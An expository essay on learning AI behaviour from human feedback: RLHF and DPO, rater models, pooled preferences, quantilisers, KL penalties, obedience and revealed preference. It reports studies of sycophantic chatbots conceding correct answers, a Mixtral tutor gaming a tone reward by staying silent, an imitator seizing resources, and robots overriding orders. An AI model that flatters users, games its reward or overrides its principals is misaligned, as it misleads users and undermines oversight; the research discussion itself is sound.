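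*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually applies the formula to language models in four steps:

1. Developers train a starting model on demonstrations.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and raters choose the one they prefer. Developers assume that these choices reflect what the raters want, and will still want later.
3. A *reward model* learns to score answers so that the raters' choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. This assumes one reward function for all raters. It also assumes that their errors are independent and become rarer as the difference in reward grows.
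4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the starting model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. This assumes that the scores are still right for answers unlike those the raters saw.

The assumption about errors is easy to violate. For example, a wrong dose in a medical answer can be hard for a rater to notice even when it matters a great deal to the patient.

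Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the policy that the last step would produce under ideal conditions:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(η r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the starting model and η sets how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose π₀ is the clone that speeds on 70 per cent of trips, and the reward comes from the passenger who preferred slow trips. With η = 1, the new policy speeds on 50 per cent of trips. With η = 2 it speeds on 30 per cent, and with η = 5 on about 3 per cent.

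*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It rearranges the same formula to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = (1/η) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so c(x) cancels out. DPO can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, by minimising the average of

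−log σ((1/η) × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]),

where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). With the passenger's comparisons and η = 1, DPO also arrives at a policy that speeds on 50 per cent of trips. Methods that skip the reward model therefore keep the same assumptions about raters, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

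### One assumption, different sets of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of feedback can be interpreted as Boltzmann-rational choices. A person chooses from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour by the robot. The higher the reward of that behaviour, the more likely the person is to choose the option. The kinds of feedback differ only in what the options are and what behaviour each one stands for.

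| Feedback | Options open to the person | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route they could have taken | The route they took |
| Comparison | The two routes on the screen | The route they picked |
| Correction | Every push they could give the robot | The robot's route, bent to fit the push |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on |

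In every row, the person must be more likely to choose what is better by their own standards. Learning from comparisons instead of demonstrations still requires assuming that the person is competent, but at comparing options rather than performing the task.

Comparisons remove one source of error, because the engineer knows which two trips the passenger compared. With demonstrations, the engineer has to guess which alternatives the driver considered, and a wrong guess can badly distort the inferred reward. But each comparison reveals little. A perfectly reliable choice between two trips conveys at most one bit of information, while a choice among 1,000 routes can convey about ten. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best feedback early on, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning.

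A rating of a single result, like a demonstration, doesn't show which alternatives the person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A passenger who expected a crash could give a good rating to a trip that someone expecting a professional driver would rate badly.

### What raters judge when they watch a clip

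For robotics and other tasks with many steps, raters often compare short clips. Most methods assume that raters prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with this assumption using two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened in it.

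They propose that raters judge by regret, which for a clip is

Σ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)),

where V\*(sₜ) is the best expected return available at step t and Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected return after the action taken there, if every later action is the best one. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 50. If the crash was avoidable at the start of the first clip and unavoidable by the end, that clip has a regret of 50. If a scrape was the best possible outcome in the second, its regret is 0.

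To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game in which every event had a known dollar value, and collected 1,812 comparisons of clips from the game. A model that gives each clip in a pair an even chance of being preferred has a log loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so the regret model described these people's choices better, though far from perfectly.

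Comparisons based on partial return can also leave the goal of a task undetermined. If the reward is −1 for every step until a van reaches its destination, the best policy is to hurry, but if it is +1, the best policy is never to arrive. Clips of equal length produce the same comparisons in both cases, because changing the reward from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to each clip's return. However, misreading regret as reward is sometimes harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studied this mistake, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that maximising the misread quantity can still give an optimal policy.

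The regret model makes the demanding assumption that raters can recognise the best actions when they see them. Knox and colleagues compare this to the assumption in imitation learning that demonstrators are optimal or nearly so. Dandekar and colleagues add that a rater's judgement depends on how well they expect the machine to drive. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better choice for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a driver who sometimes slips. In their study, three groups of 46 people compared clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group had first watched the car drive well, one had watched it crash, and one had seen no introductory video. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group without a video.

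In their simulations, the learned policy had a lower average return when raters misjudged how often the agent moved at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced a policy with an average return of −7.36, while raters who assumed perfect control produced one with −8.45. When the agent never moved at random, the return fell from 7.92 to 3.47 if raters believed that half its moves were random.

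Recent papers make different assumptions about what raters have in mind. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that raters understand what would follow from the policy they are evaluating, which is a weaker assumption than that they know the best policy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models with a training formula similar to DPO's. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the choice between partial return and regret makes little difference for a single chatbot answer. The choice matters more when a model works through a long task and raters see only part of it.

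### Raters who want different things

RLHF commonly pools comparisons from many people and discards the information about who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that if the data cover all pairs of options equally, the fitted reward ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

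Suppose 60 per cent of a car's passengers are in a hurry and gain 1 each from travelling at 110 km/h instead of the limit of 100. The other 40 per cent are frightened and lose 10 each. On average, 110 is worse by 3.4. But comparisons record only which speed each passenger prefers, not how strongly. Since 60 per cent of them favour 110, the fitted reward is higher for 110 by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and a car that maximises this reward will break the limit.

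Suppose the engineer also includes trips at 90. The hurried passengers rank the speeds 110, 100, 90, and the frightened ones rank them 100, 90, 110.

| Speed | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 60% against 100, 60% against 90 | 60% |
| 100 | 40% against 110, 100% against 90 | 70% |
| 90 | 40% against 110, 0% against 100 | 20% |

The machine now drives at 100, although no passenger has changed their mind and nobody's favourite speed is 90. Whoever chose which trips to compare therefore decided whether the car breaks the limit. The hurried passengers could also get the speed they want by lying. If they all claimed to prefer 90 to 100, the average for 100 would fall to 40 per cent and 110 would win.

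Pooling comparisons doesn't distort the ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, except with some unusual distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without this condition, no method can always recover each option's average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Checking whether raters agree does not solve the problem either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who share working conditions may also share the resulting biases. For example, raters who are all tired at the end of a shift may agree on the shorter answer because they are tired. Averaging more ratings does not remove a shared bias, just as averaging more demonstrations would not correct for the badly placed camera that made every operator miss to the left.

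### Approval of flattering answers

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five chatbots. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user challenged its answer.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred, though raters also tended to favour truthful answers. In another experiment, crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected a misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Here a rater's ignorance affects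 comparisons as well as demonstrations, because someone who does not know the truth can neither write the correct answer nor dependably pick it out.

A rater can also choose a flattering answer because it seems kinder, even while knowing that it is false. The choice then shows what the rater approves of, but not what would inform the user. Shapira and colleagues show how training amplifies such a bias. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsement 0.5 higher than every correction. With η = 2, the trained model endorses the belief 54 per cent of the time. If corrections score 0.5 higher instead, the rate falls to 14 per cent.

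On about 30 to 40 per cent of test questions that included a false suggestion from the user, public reward models scored answers endorsing the suggestion higher on average than answers that did not. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

More recent evidence makes it harder to blame raters in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets of human comparisons. The gap between how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.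 When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The results therefore seem to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Sycophancy can also come from the demonstrations. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure it in three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, the scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised the scores on a test of social flattery from between 41 and 53 per cent to between 75 and 84 per cent, but lowered them on a test of whether models abandon correct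 answers under pressure.

These results are compatible with the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe, since a reward that favours correction on most questions and endorsement on others could have little overall effect. The results also don't fully rule out the raters' influence. If some of the demonstrations came from chatbots that had learned from ratings, the raters' tastes could have entered through those demonstrations.

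The formula for RLHF shows how the two sets of assumptions combine. For two possible answers,

new odds = old odds × exp(η × difference in reward).

The old odds come from the demonstrations, and the difference in reward comes from the raters. If the demonstrators were mostly right, the penalty for moving away from the starting model helps preserve their good behaviour despite the raters' mistakes. In the earlier example, if the starting model endorsed the false belief 1 per cent of the time, the same biased reward would raise the rate to only 2.7 per cent. If the demonstrators were mostly wrong, the penalty helps preserve their errors, and correcting them takes a larger η, which means relying more on the raters.

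As with a cloned robot policy, later training cannot strengthen an answer that the starting model never gives. Raters also usually see only answers from the starting model or one like it. The demonstrations therefore limit what the model can learn from comparisons.

Raters can correct demonstrators' mistakes only if they do not make the same ones. Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities, which treats each piece as independent evidence about a single reward. If demonstrators and raters share a misconception, multiplying the probabilities counts the same error twice.

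### Better models of raters, and written principles

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional reward models*, which give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. This drops the assumption that one score fits all raters, but the engineer now assumes a form for the distribution and treats the scores of two answers as independent draws. The engineer must also decide how to handle disagreement.

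They tested the method on the Anthropic dataset, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range of scores did so 13.4 per cent of the time, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Such caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but if applied everywhere, it could let a few people with extreme views veto an answer that nearly everyone wants.

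Another approach is to get raters to choose the way the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge clips by partial return or by regret, and their choices moved closer to the model they had learned. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some cases. This approach reduces the need to guess how raters choose, but it assumes that the training changes only how they express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. The training also did not carry over to a new task, possibly because people were tired.

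For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. Developers then no longer have to trust raters to mark down such answers. Instead, they need a reliable way to detect endorsement and to decide which beliefs are false, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for politics.

Developers can also replace some human ratings with ratings from a model that applies written principles. For part of Claude 2's training, Anthropic had people judge helpfulness and an AI judge harmlessness. The model's ratings don't rely on human raters' tastes, but developers have to assume that the principles are good and that the model applies them as intended.

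Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this can go wrong by searching for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward flattery. They trained a small model with scoring instructions that stressed these values and compared it with versions trained on instructions that played them down. Stressing the values raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it, so written principles do not generally cause flattery. A judge given a principle such as "be considerate to passengers" would still have to decide whether a considerate car speeds for someone who is late.

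## Is copying people safer than pursuing what they seem to want?

A reward function inferred from people's behaviour can fit everything they did and still be wrong about things they never tried. Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h, and the driver's log contains 70 trips at 110 and 30 at 90. With β = 1, the inferred reward is 0.847 higher for driving at 110 than at 90. An engineer who assumes that reward rises linearly with speed would infer a gain of 0.042 for each extra km/h. A machine that maximises this reward drives as fast as the car can go, perhaps 200 km/h, while a clone that samples from the recorded speeds never exceeds 110.

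*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however strict the limit on error in a reward function, some function within the limit leads to catastrophe when a machine maximises it. The proof alters the true reward only in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. The resulting function is unnatural, and according to the paper, most natural candidates would probably be well aligned if the limit is strict. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes conditions under which a safe reward function would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a learned reward predicts well which outputs people accept, but training a model to maximise it makes acceptable outputs rarer.

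### The case for copying

A policy that closely imitates its demonstrator does about as much harm as the demonstrator would, even if the engineer forgot to measure some kinds of harm. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A machine that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training makes the imitation more accurate.

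One of the six counterarguments Cohen and Hutter answer is that a program that predicts people well must decide what to think about, so it may contain a part that pursues accurate prediction as a goal and seizes resources to achieve it. They reply that this part's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation, so the simplest model it could have of its own effects is one in which its choices never do. Their reply concerns what an advanced imitator would probably learn, and it assumes that the imitation is good. But language models fine-tuned on bad advice have given malicious answers on unrelated subjects, so a trained model can behave in ways its examples don't show.

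Copying people requires only that the results of their conduct be acceptable on average, even if the conduct itself is not good. Suppose drivers on a road cause one serious accident in every 10,000 trips. Many of them speed, but a town that tolerates this accident rate could accept automated drivers that copy them and make the same trips with the same results. Someone still has to decide whether the rate is tolerable, and cyclists may disagree with that decision.

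### Choosing among the better human actions

Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise between copying and maximising, the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.) It chooses an action as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, such as the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them.
2. Rank these actions by the reward function.
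3. Keep the best fraction q.
4. Pick one at random from that fraction, in proportion to its weight.

At q = 1 this is plain copying. As q shrinks, it approaches choosing the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

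With q = 0.1, an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 1 in 1,000. It reaches that limit only if all the accidents happen on the fastest tenth of trips. The limit holds even if the reward function leaves out accidents.

The same calculation shows when maximising is dangerous. If the driver can only speed or keep to the limit, a machine that always speeds raises the probability of speeding from 0.7 to 1, so expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. But if people drive at 200 km/h on one trip in a million, a machine that always drives at that speed makes that action a million times more likely.

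Taylor also proved that quantilising earns the most reward possible under a given cap on how much more likely any action may become. The essay *when to use quantilization* adds that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the reward does not give the same protection, because the machine may still choose a single action, which may do huge harm that the reward doesn't capture.

The protection weakens when a machine makes many decisions. Suppose a car's brakes fail only if its trips are among the fastest tenth on three days running. If people choose their speed independently each day, the probability of failure is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. A quantiliser that picks from the fastest tenth every day makes failure certain. Picking from the best tenth of complete three-day plans would limit the probability to 1 in 100, but would improve each trip by less. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers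 do badly in repeated games and depend strongly on the base distribution. A quantiliser based on a skilled fraudster's actions, for example, would still commit fraud.

### Asking when unsure

A clone can also misjudge an unfamiliar situation and do something its demonstrator never would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the demonstrator assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose, so it asks more often when the models disagree.

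Suppose three plausible models give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 that the driver speeds. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, so it speeds on 60 per cent of trips, keeps to the limit on 20 per cent, and asks on the remaining 20 per cent. If the road is flooded and two models give probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9 for speeding, the lowest figures are 0.05 for speeding and 0.1 for keeping to the limit, so the imitator asks 85 per cent of the time.

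The researchers prove that the probability that the imitator asks for help tends to shrink towards zero. In their simulated example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs.

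Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events which would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. However, this guarantee is very loose. With the settings of the travel example, the formula limits an event's probability under the imitator to less than 1 only if its probability under the demonstrator has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The proofs also assume that one of the imitator's models is exactly right, which they admit is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator.

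*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a related guarantee for an agent that asks a mentor for help in situations unlike its earlier experience. The agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some mistakes are irreparable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent without a mentor and lets it abstain from acting in unfamiliar situations. This requires a safe way to do nothing, which may not exist for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

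### Penalties for departing from human conduct

The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting model in RLHF usually measures distance by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

where π is the new policy and β the starting one. It is infinite if π ever takes an action to which β gives zero probability. If β were exactly the policy of a trusted person, a limit on this distance would therefore exclude everything that person would never do.

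In practice β is only a learned imitation of the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to the imitation but infinitely far from the person. Suppose a careful driver never overtakes on a blind bend, but an imitation learned from limited data gives overtaking a probability of 0.5 per cent. A machine that overtakes there 0.5 per cent of the time incurs no penalty for departing from the imitation.

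Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and favours short programs. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Every model of the driver has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, such as snow in June, and then maximises the reward.
2. The twin's program needs only a few extra instructions. If these take 20 bits, the twin starts with at least a millionth of the original model's weight.
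3. The recorded trips fit both models equally well, so they cannot reduce the twin's share.
4. When it snows in June, a machine can start maximising the reward at a total KL cost of about 20 bits, however long it continues.

More demonstrations help extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

To test part of this reasoning, the researchers trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. They rewarded it more when a simulated student replied in a more positive tone, and limited its KL divergence from the starting model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. A limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the starting model does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers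 doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. Another language model judged the original teacher better in 84.7 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 88.7 per cent with the 20-nat version.

This is one experiment with a harmless outcome, and no computer could run the idealised imitator. But the experiment shows that a modest total penalty can permit a lasting change of behaviour, because the machine incurs most of the penalty when it switches.

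Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggested replacing β with a conservative imitator, which very likely never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. If so, a policy close to the imitator must be at least as close to the demonstrator. However, they knew of no practical way to compute the imitator.

Another remedy is to penalise a policy for reaching different situations from the starting policy, rather than for taking different actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that this worked consistently better in five test environments. In a glucose-control test, for instance, it directly keeps glucose levels close to those under the starting policy.

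*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a machine that maximises reward most of the time but is pessimistic about novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the machine's model allows for rewards as low as −L. When the machine's expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is 100 and the machine otherwise expects rewards of 1, a 2 per cent chance of being stuck at −100 is enough to bring in the mentor. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, to show the machine useful strategies. The machine eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. A simple event is very unlikely to happen for the first time unless a mentor causes it. As with the idealised imitator, nobody could run this machine exactly.

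### When copied conduct does harm

Even a perfect copy can do harm that its demonstrator did not, because a company can run it millions of times. Suppose a driver avoids a traffic jam by cutting through a side street, where each car delays every other car by 0.01 minutes. Ten cars lose 0.9 minutes in total, but 10,000 cars lose about a million. This harm does not appear in the demonstrator's record, and the cloning guarantee does not cover it, because the harm of each trip depends on what the other copies do. Copies also share their errors, so a million clones may all misread the same sign on the same morning, whereas a million different drivers would be more likely to make scattered mistakes.

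A machine may also lack the abilities that made the original action sensible. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95 per cent of attempts and knocks them over on the other 5 per cent. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. It therefore minimises its KL divergence from the person by failing every time. Always failing gives a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, whereas succeeding slowly gives an infinite divergence because the person never does that.

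Christiano accepts that copying is a simple and robust way to exclude most catastrophes when a machine can copy exactly, but he expects that most machines won't be able to do this in any complex task. He thinks the sensible response is to maximise either an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well the machine reproduced the intended behaviour. That brings back the risks of maximising a slightly wrong reward.

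Copying also misses improvements that no demonstrator makes. If people never drive in the safest possible way or the most reckless way, a strict limit on unfamiliar actions excludes both.

People may not want a machine to copy them. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) imagines a listener who behaves badly, for instance by raiding the fridge, and does not want a robot to do the same. He explains that the robot need not copy such behaviour and might even help the person resist it. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes Russell's later proposal that machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as highly uncertain.

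This is a good reason not to copy the driver who misreads the speedometer. But to help someone resist raiding the fridge, a robot has to conclude that they would rather not raid it, and their visits suggest the opposite. Uncertainty makes the robot more cautious only if the explanations it considers include the right one.

### Orders from a person who makes mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants. A self-driving car should obey when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual control by accident.

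If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of the person is correct, the robot that infers preferences does at least as well on average as the obedient one. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

The result can reverse if the robot's reward function lacks something the person cares about. Suppose a driving assistant represents only speed and travel time, and its owner orders it to slow down whenever children are near the road. The assistant may treat these orders as mistakes and not slow down. In simulations, robots with missing features sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient, and these robots still did better than those that always obeyed.

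Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features:

1. Obey every order for a trial period, such as ten orders.
2. For each order, find the reward function that makes that order most probable, ignoring all the others.
3. Check whether the order is the best action under that reward function. It should be, if any reward function the robot can represent makes it best.
4. If this often fails, keep obeying.

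In the simulations, this robot did better than a robot without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, so their errors were random. A person who consistently gives the wrong order, perhaps because of a faulty speedometer, could pass the test and still mislead the robot.

### What favours each approach

The best choice depends partly on what the reward function might leave out. The essay *when to use quantilization* compares worst-case guarantees, each of which can be illustrated with driving.

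| What the reward function may omit | Approach with the best guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm up to a known limit | Maximising, or copying if ordinary harm is far below the limit | Choosing a space in an empty car park |
| Unlimited harm but no benefit | Quantilising, or copying if the better human actions gain little | Choosing a speed on a public road |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Copying | Redesigning a country's road network |

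These guarantees assume that the hidden harm of ordinary human conduct is known to be limited. Copying keeps that harm low in practice only if the machine also has abilities and information like the demonstrator's, and if the number of machines in use does not change the effect of each action.

Inferring what people want is more attractive when they often make errors of a kind the engineer understands, when the reward function includes everything important, and when someone can notice and reverse a bad decision. An assistant that suggests a lower speed to the driver with the faulty speedometer meets these conditions fairly well, because the driver can reject the suggestion. An assistant that controls the accelerator and can ignore the driver requires much stronger evidence that it has correctly inferred what the driver wants.

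## Does choosing something show that it is good for the chooser?

Suppose an assistant correctly infers that the driver prefers speeding. Acting on that preference helps the driver only if satisfying it is good for the driver. Developers who learn from people's choices often rely, sometimes without stating it, on this argument:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. Getting what they prefer is good for them.
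3. So a system that gives people what they choose benefits them.

The argument leaves out anyone else on the road. Even for the person choosing, both premises have well-known exceptions.

### From choice to preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to explain what consumers buy without assuming anything about how much satisfaction they feel. He proposed instead that someone who picks one bundle of goods when they could afford another never picks the second when they could afford the first. His approach became known as *revealed preference* theory. In the strictest form of the theory, "the driver prefers speeding" means only that the driver speeds when both options are available. The first premise is then true by definition, but we can no longer infer from it what the driver wants in the ordinary sense.

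The driver sped on 70 trips and kept to the limit on 30. This also violates Samuelson's condition, unless the driver was indifferent between speeding and keeping to the limit, or the trips differed in ways the log omits.

Amartya Sen objected in 1973 and 1977 that people also choose out of habit, to follow a social norm, or from *commitment*, which can lead them to do something they believe will leave them worse off. A driver who obeys the speed limit near a school at midnight, out of respect for the law, may gain nothing by it. An observer who assumes every choice serves the chooser would conclude that this driver enjoys going slowly.

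The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only to an observer who knows what the person believed. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47 per cent of people in New York who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. The courts assumed that these people wanted to stay away, and threatened them with arrest. When researchers redesigned the confusing summons form so that the time and place were near the top, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. The form therefore seems to have caused about one in seven of the absences.

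Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference theory against this kind of criticism. She accepts that economists need to know how people understand their options, but argues that they can still treat preferences as patterns of choice among those options. For the driver whose speedometer reads 10 km/h too low, the option would be "drive with the needle at 100", not "drive at 110". This is a good defence of the theory as a way to predict behaviour, but it gives less support to conclusions about welfare, because even a perfectly consistent pattern of choice can come from habit or commitment.

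Ludwig and colleagues write the gap between choice and considered preference as

ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X),

where D(X) is what a person chooses in circumstances X, and D\*(X) is what they would choose after careful thought with all the information they could feasibly have had. People who appeal to revealed preference assume that ε is zero, or close enough to ignore. Designers of nudges assume that nearly everyone errs in the same direction, for instance by saving too little. Designers of traditional recommender systems assume that errors average out among similar people, which is false of any error those people share.

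### From preference to benefit

According to the simplest preference theory of welfare, people are better off the more of their actual preferences are satisfied. This theory has trouble with preferences based on false beliefs. If someone with a nut allergy orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts, they get what they wanted but end up in hospital.

Many philosophers therefore count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed a more careful view, which counts what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of a person would want their actual self to want. The difference matters because the informed self and the actual self may need different things. A driver who knew every road would not need a map, but would want their actual self, who doesn't know the roads, to carry one.

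Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that such corrections bring in standards from outside the preferences. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice. The chooser's behaviour does not determine either of these, just as it does not determine which preferences count as biased.

Information may not help someone whose preferences have adapted to a lack of options. Jon Elster named this problem after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied it to poverty and oppression. People who have long gone without schooling, health care or rights may stop wanting them and report that they are content. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, these people are doing well. If a tutoring program learns from the choices of a woman whose village takes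 girls out of school at twelve, and she never asks for mathematics, the program will never offer it. Nussbaum proposes judging people's situations by what they are able to do and be, using a list of central capabilities such as bodily health.

Critics reply that overriding such preferences is paternalistic. An outsider who dismisses a poor woman's wishes as a product of her poverty denies her the authority to judge her own good, which rich people keep even though their preferences also adapt to their surroundings. She may also have wanted something better all along and chosen sensibly among bad options. And some adaptation is healthy, as when a runner who loses a leg comes to love swimming.

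The charge of paternalism is strong when people are forced to live by someone else's list, but much weaker when they are only offered something they have not asked for. The tutoring program could suggest a mathematics lesson and leave the woman free to decline it, but training it only to predict her choices would not teach it to make the suggestion.

### Platforms that learn from clicks

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. They apply the idea to online platforms by modelling a user with two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the platform and when it has seen enough. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves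 on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

Let q be the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested, and p the probability that the impulsive self takes over. An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. Then

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

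expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers the extra items the user views on impulse. If the expected value is negative, the user stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Probability p that impulse takes over | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
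| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

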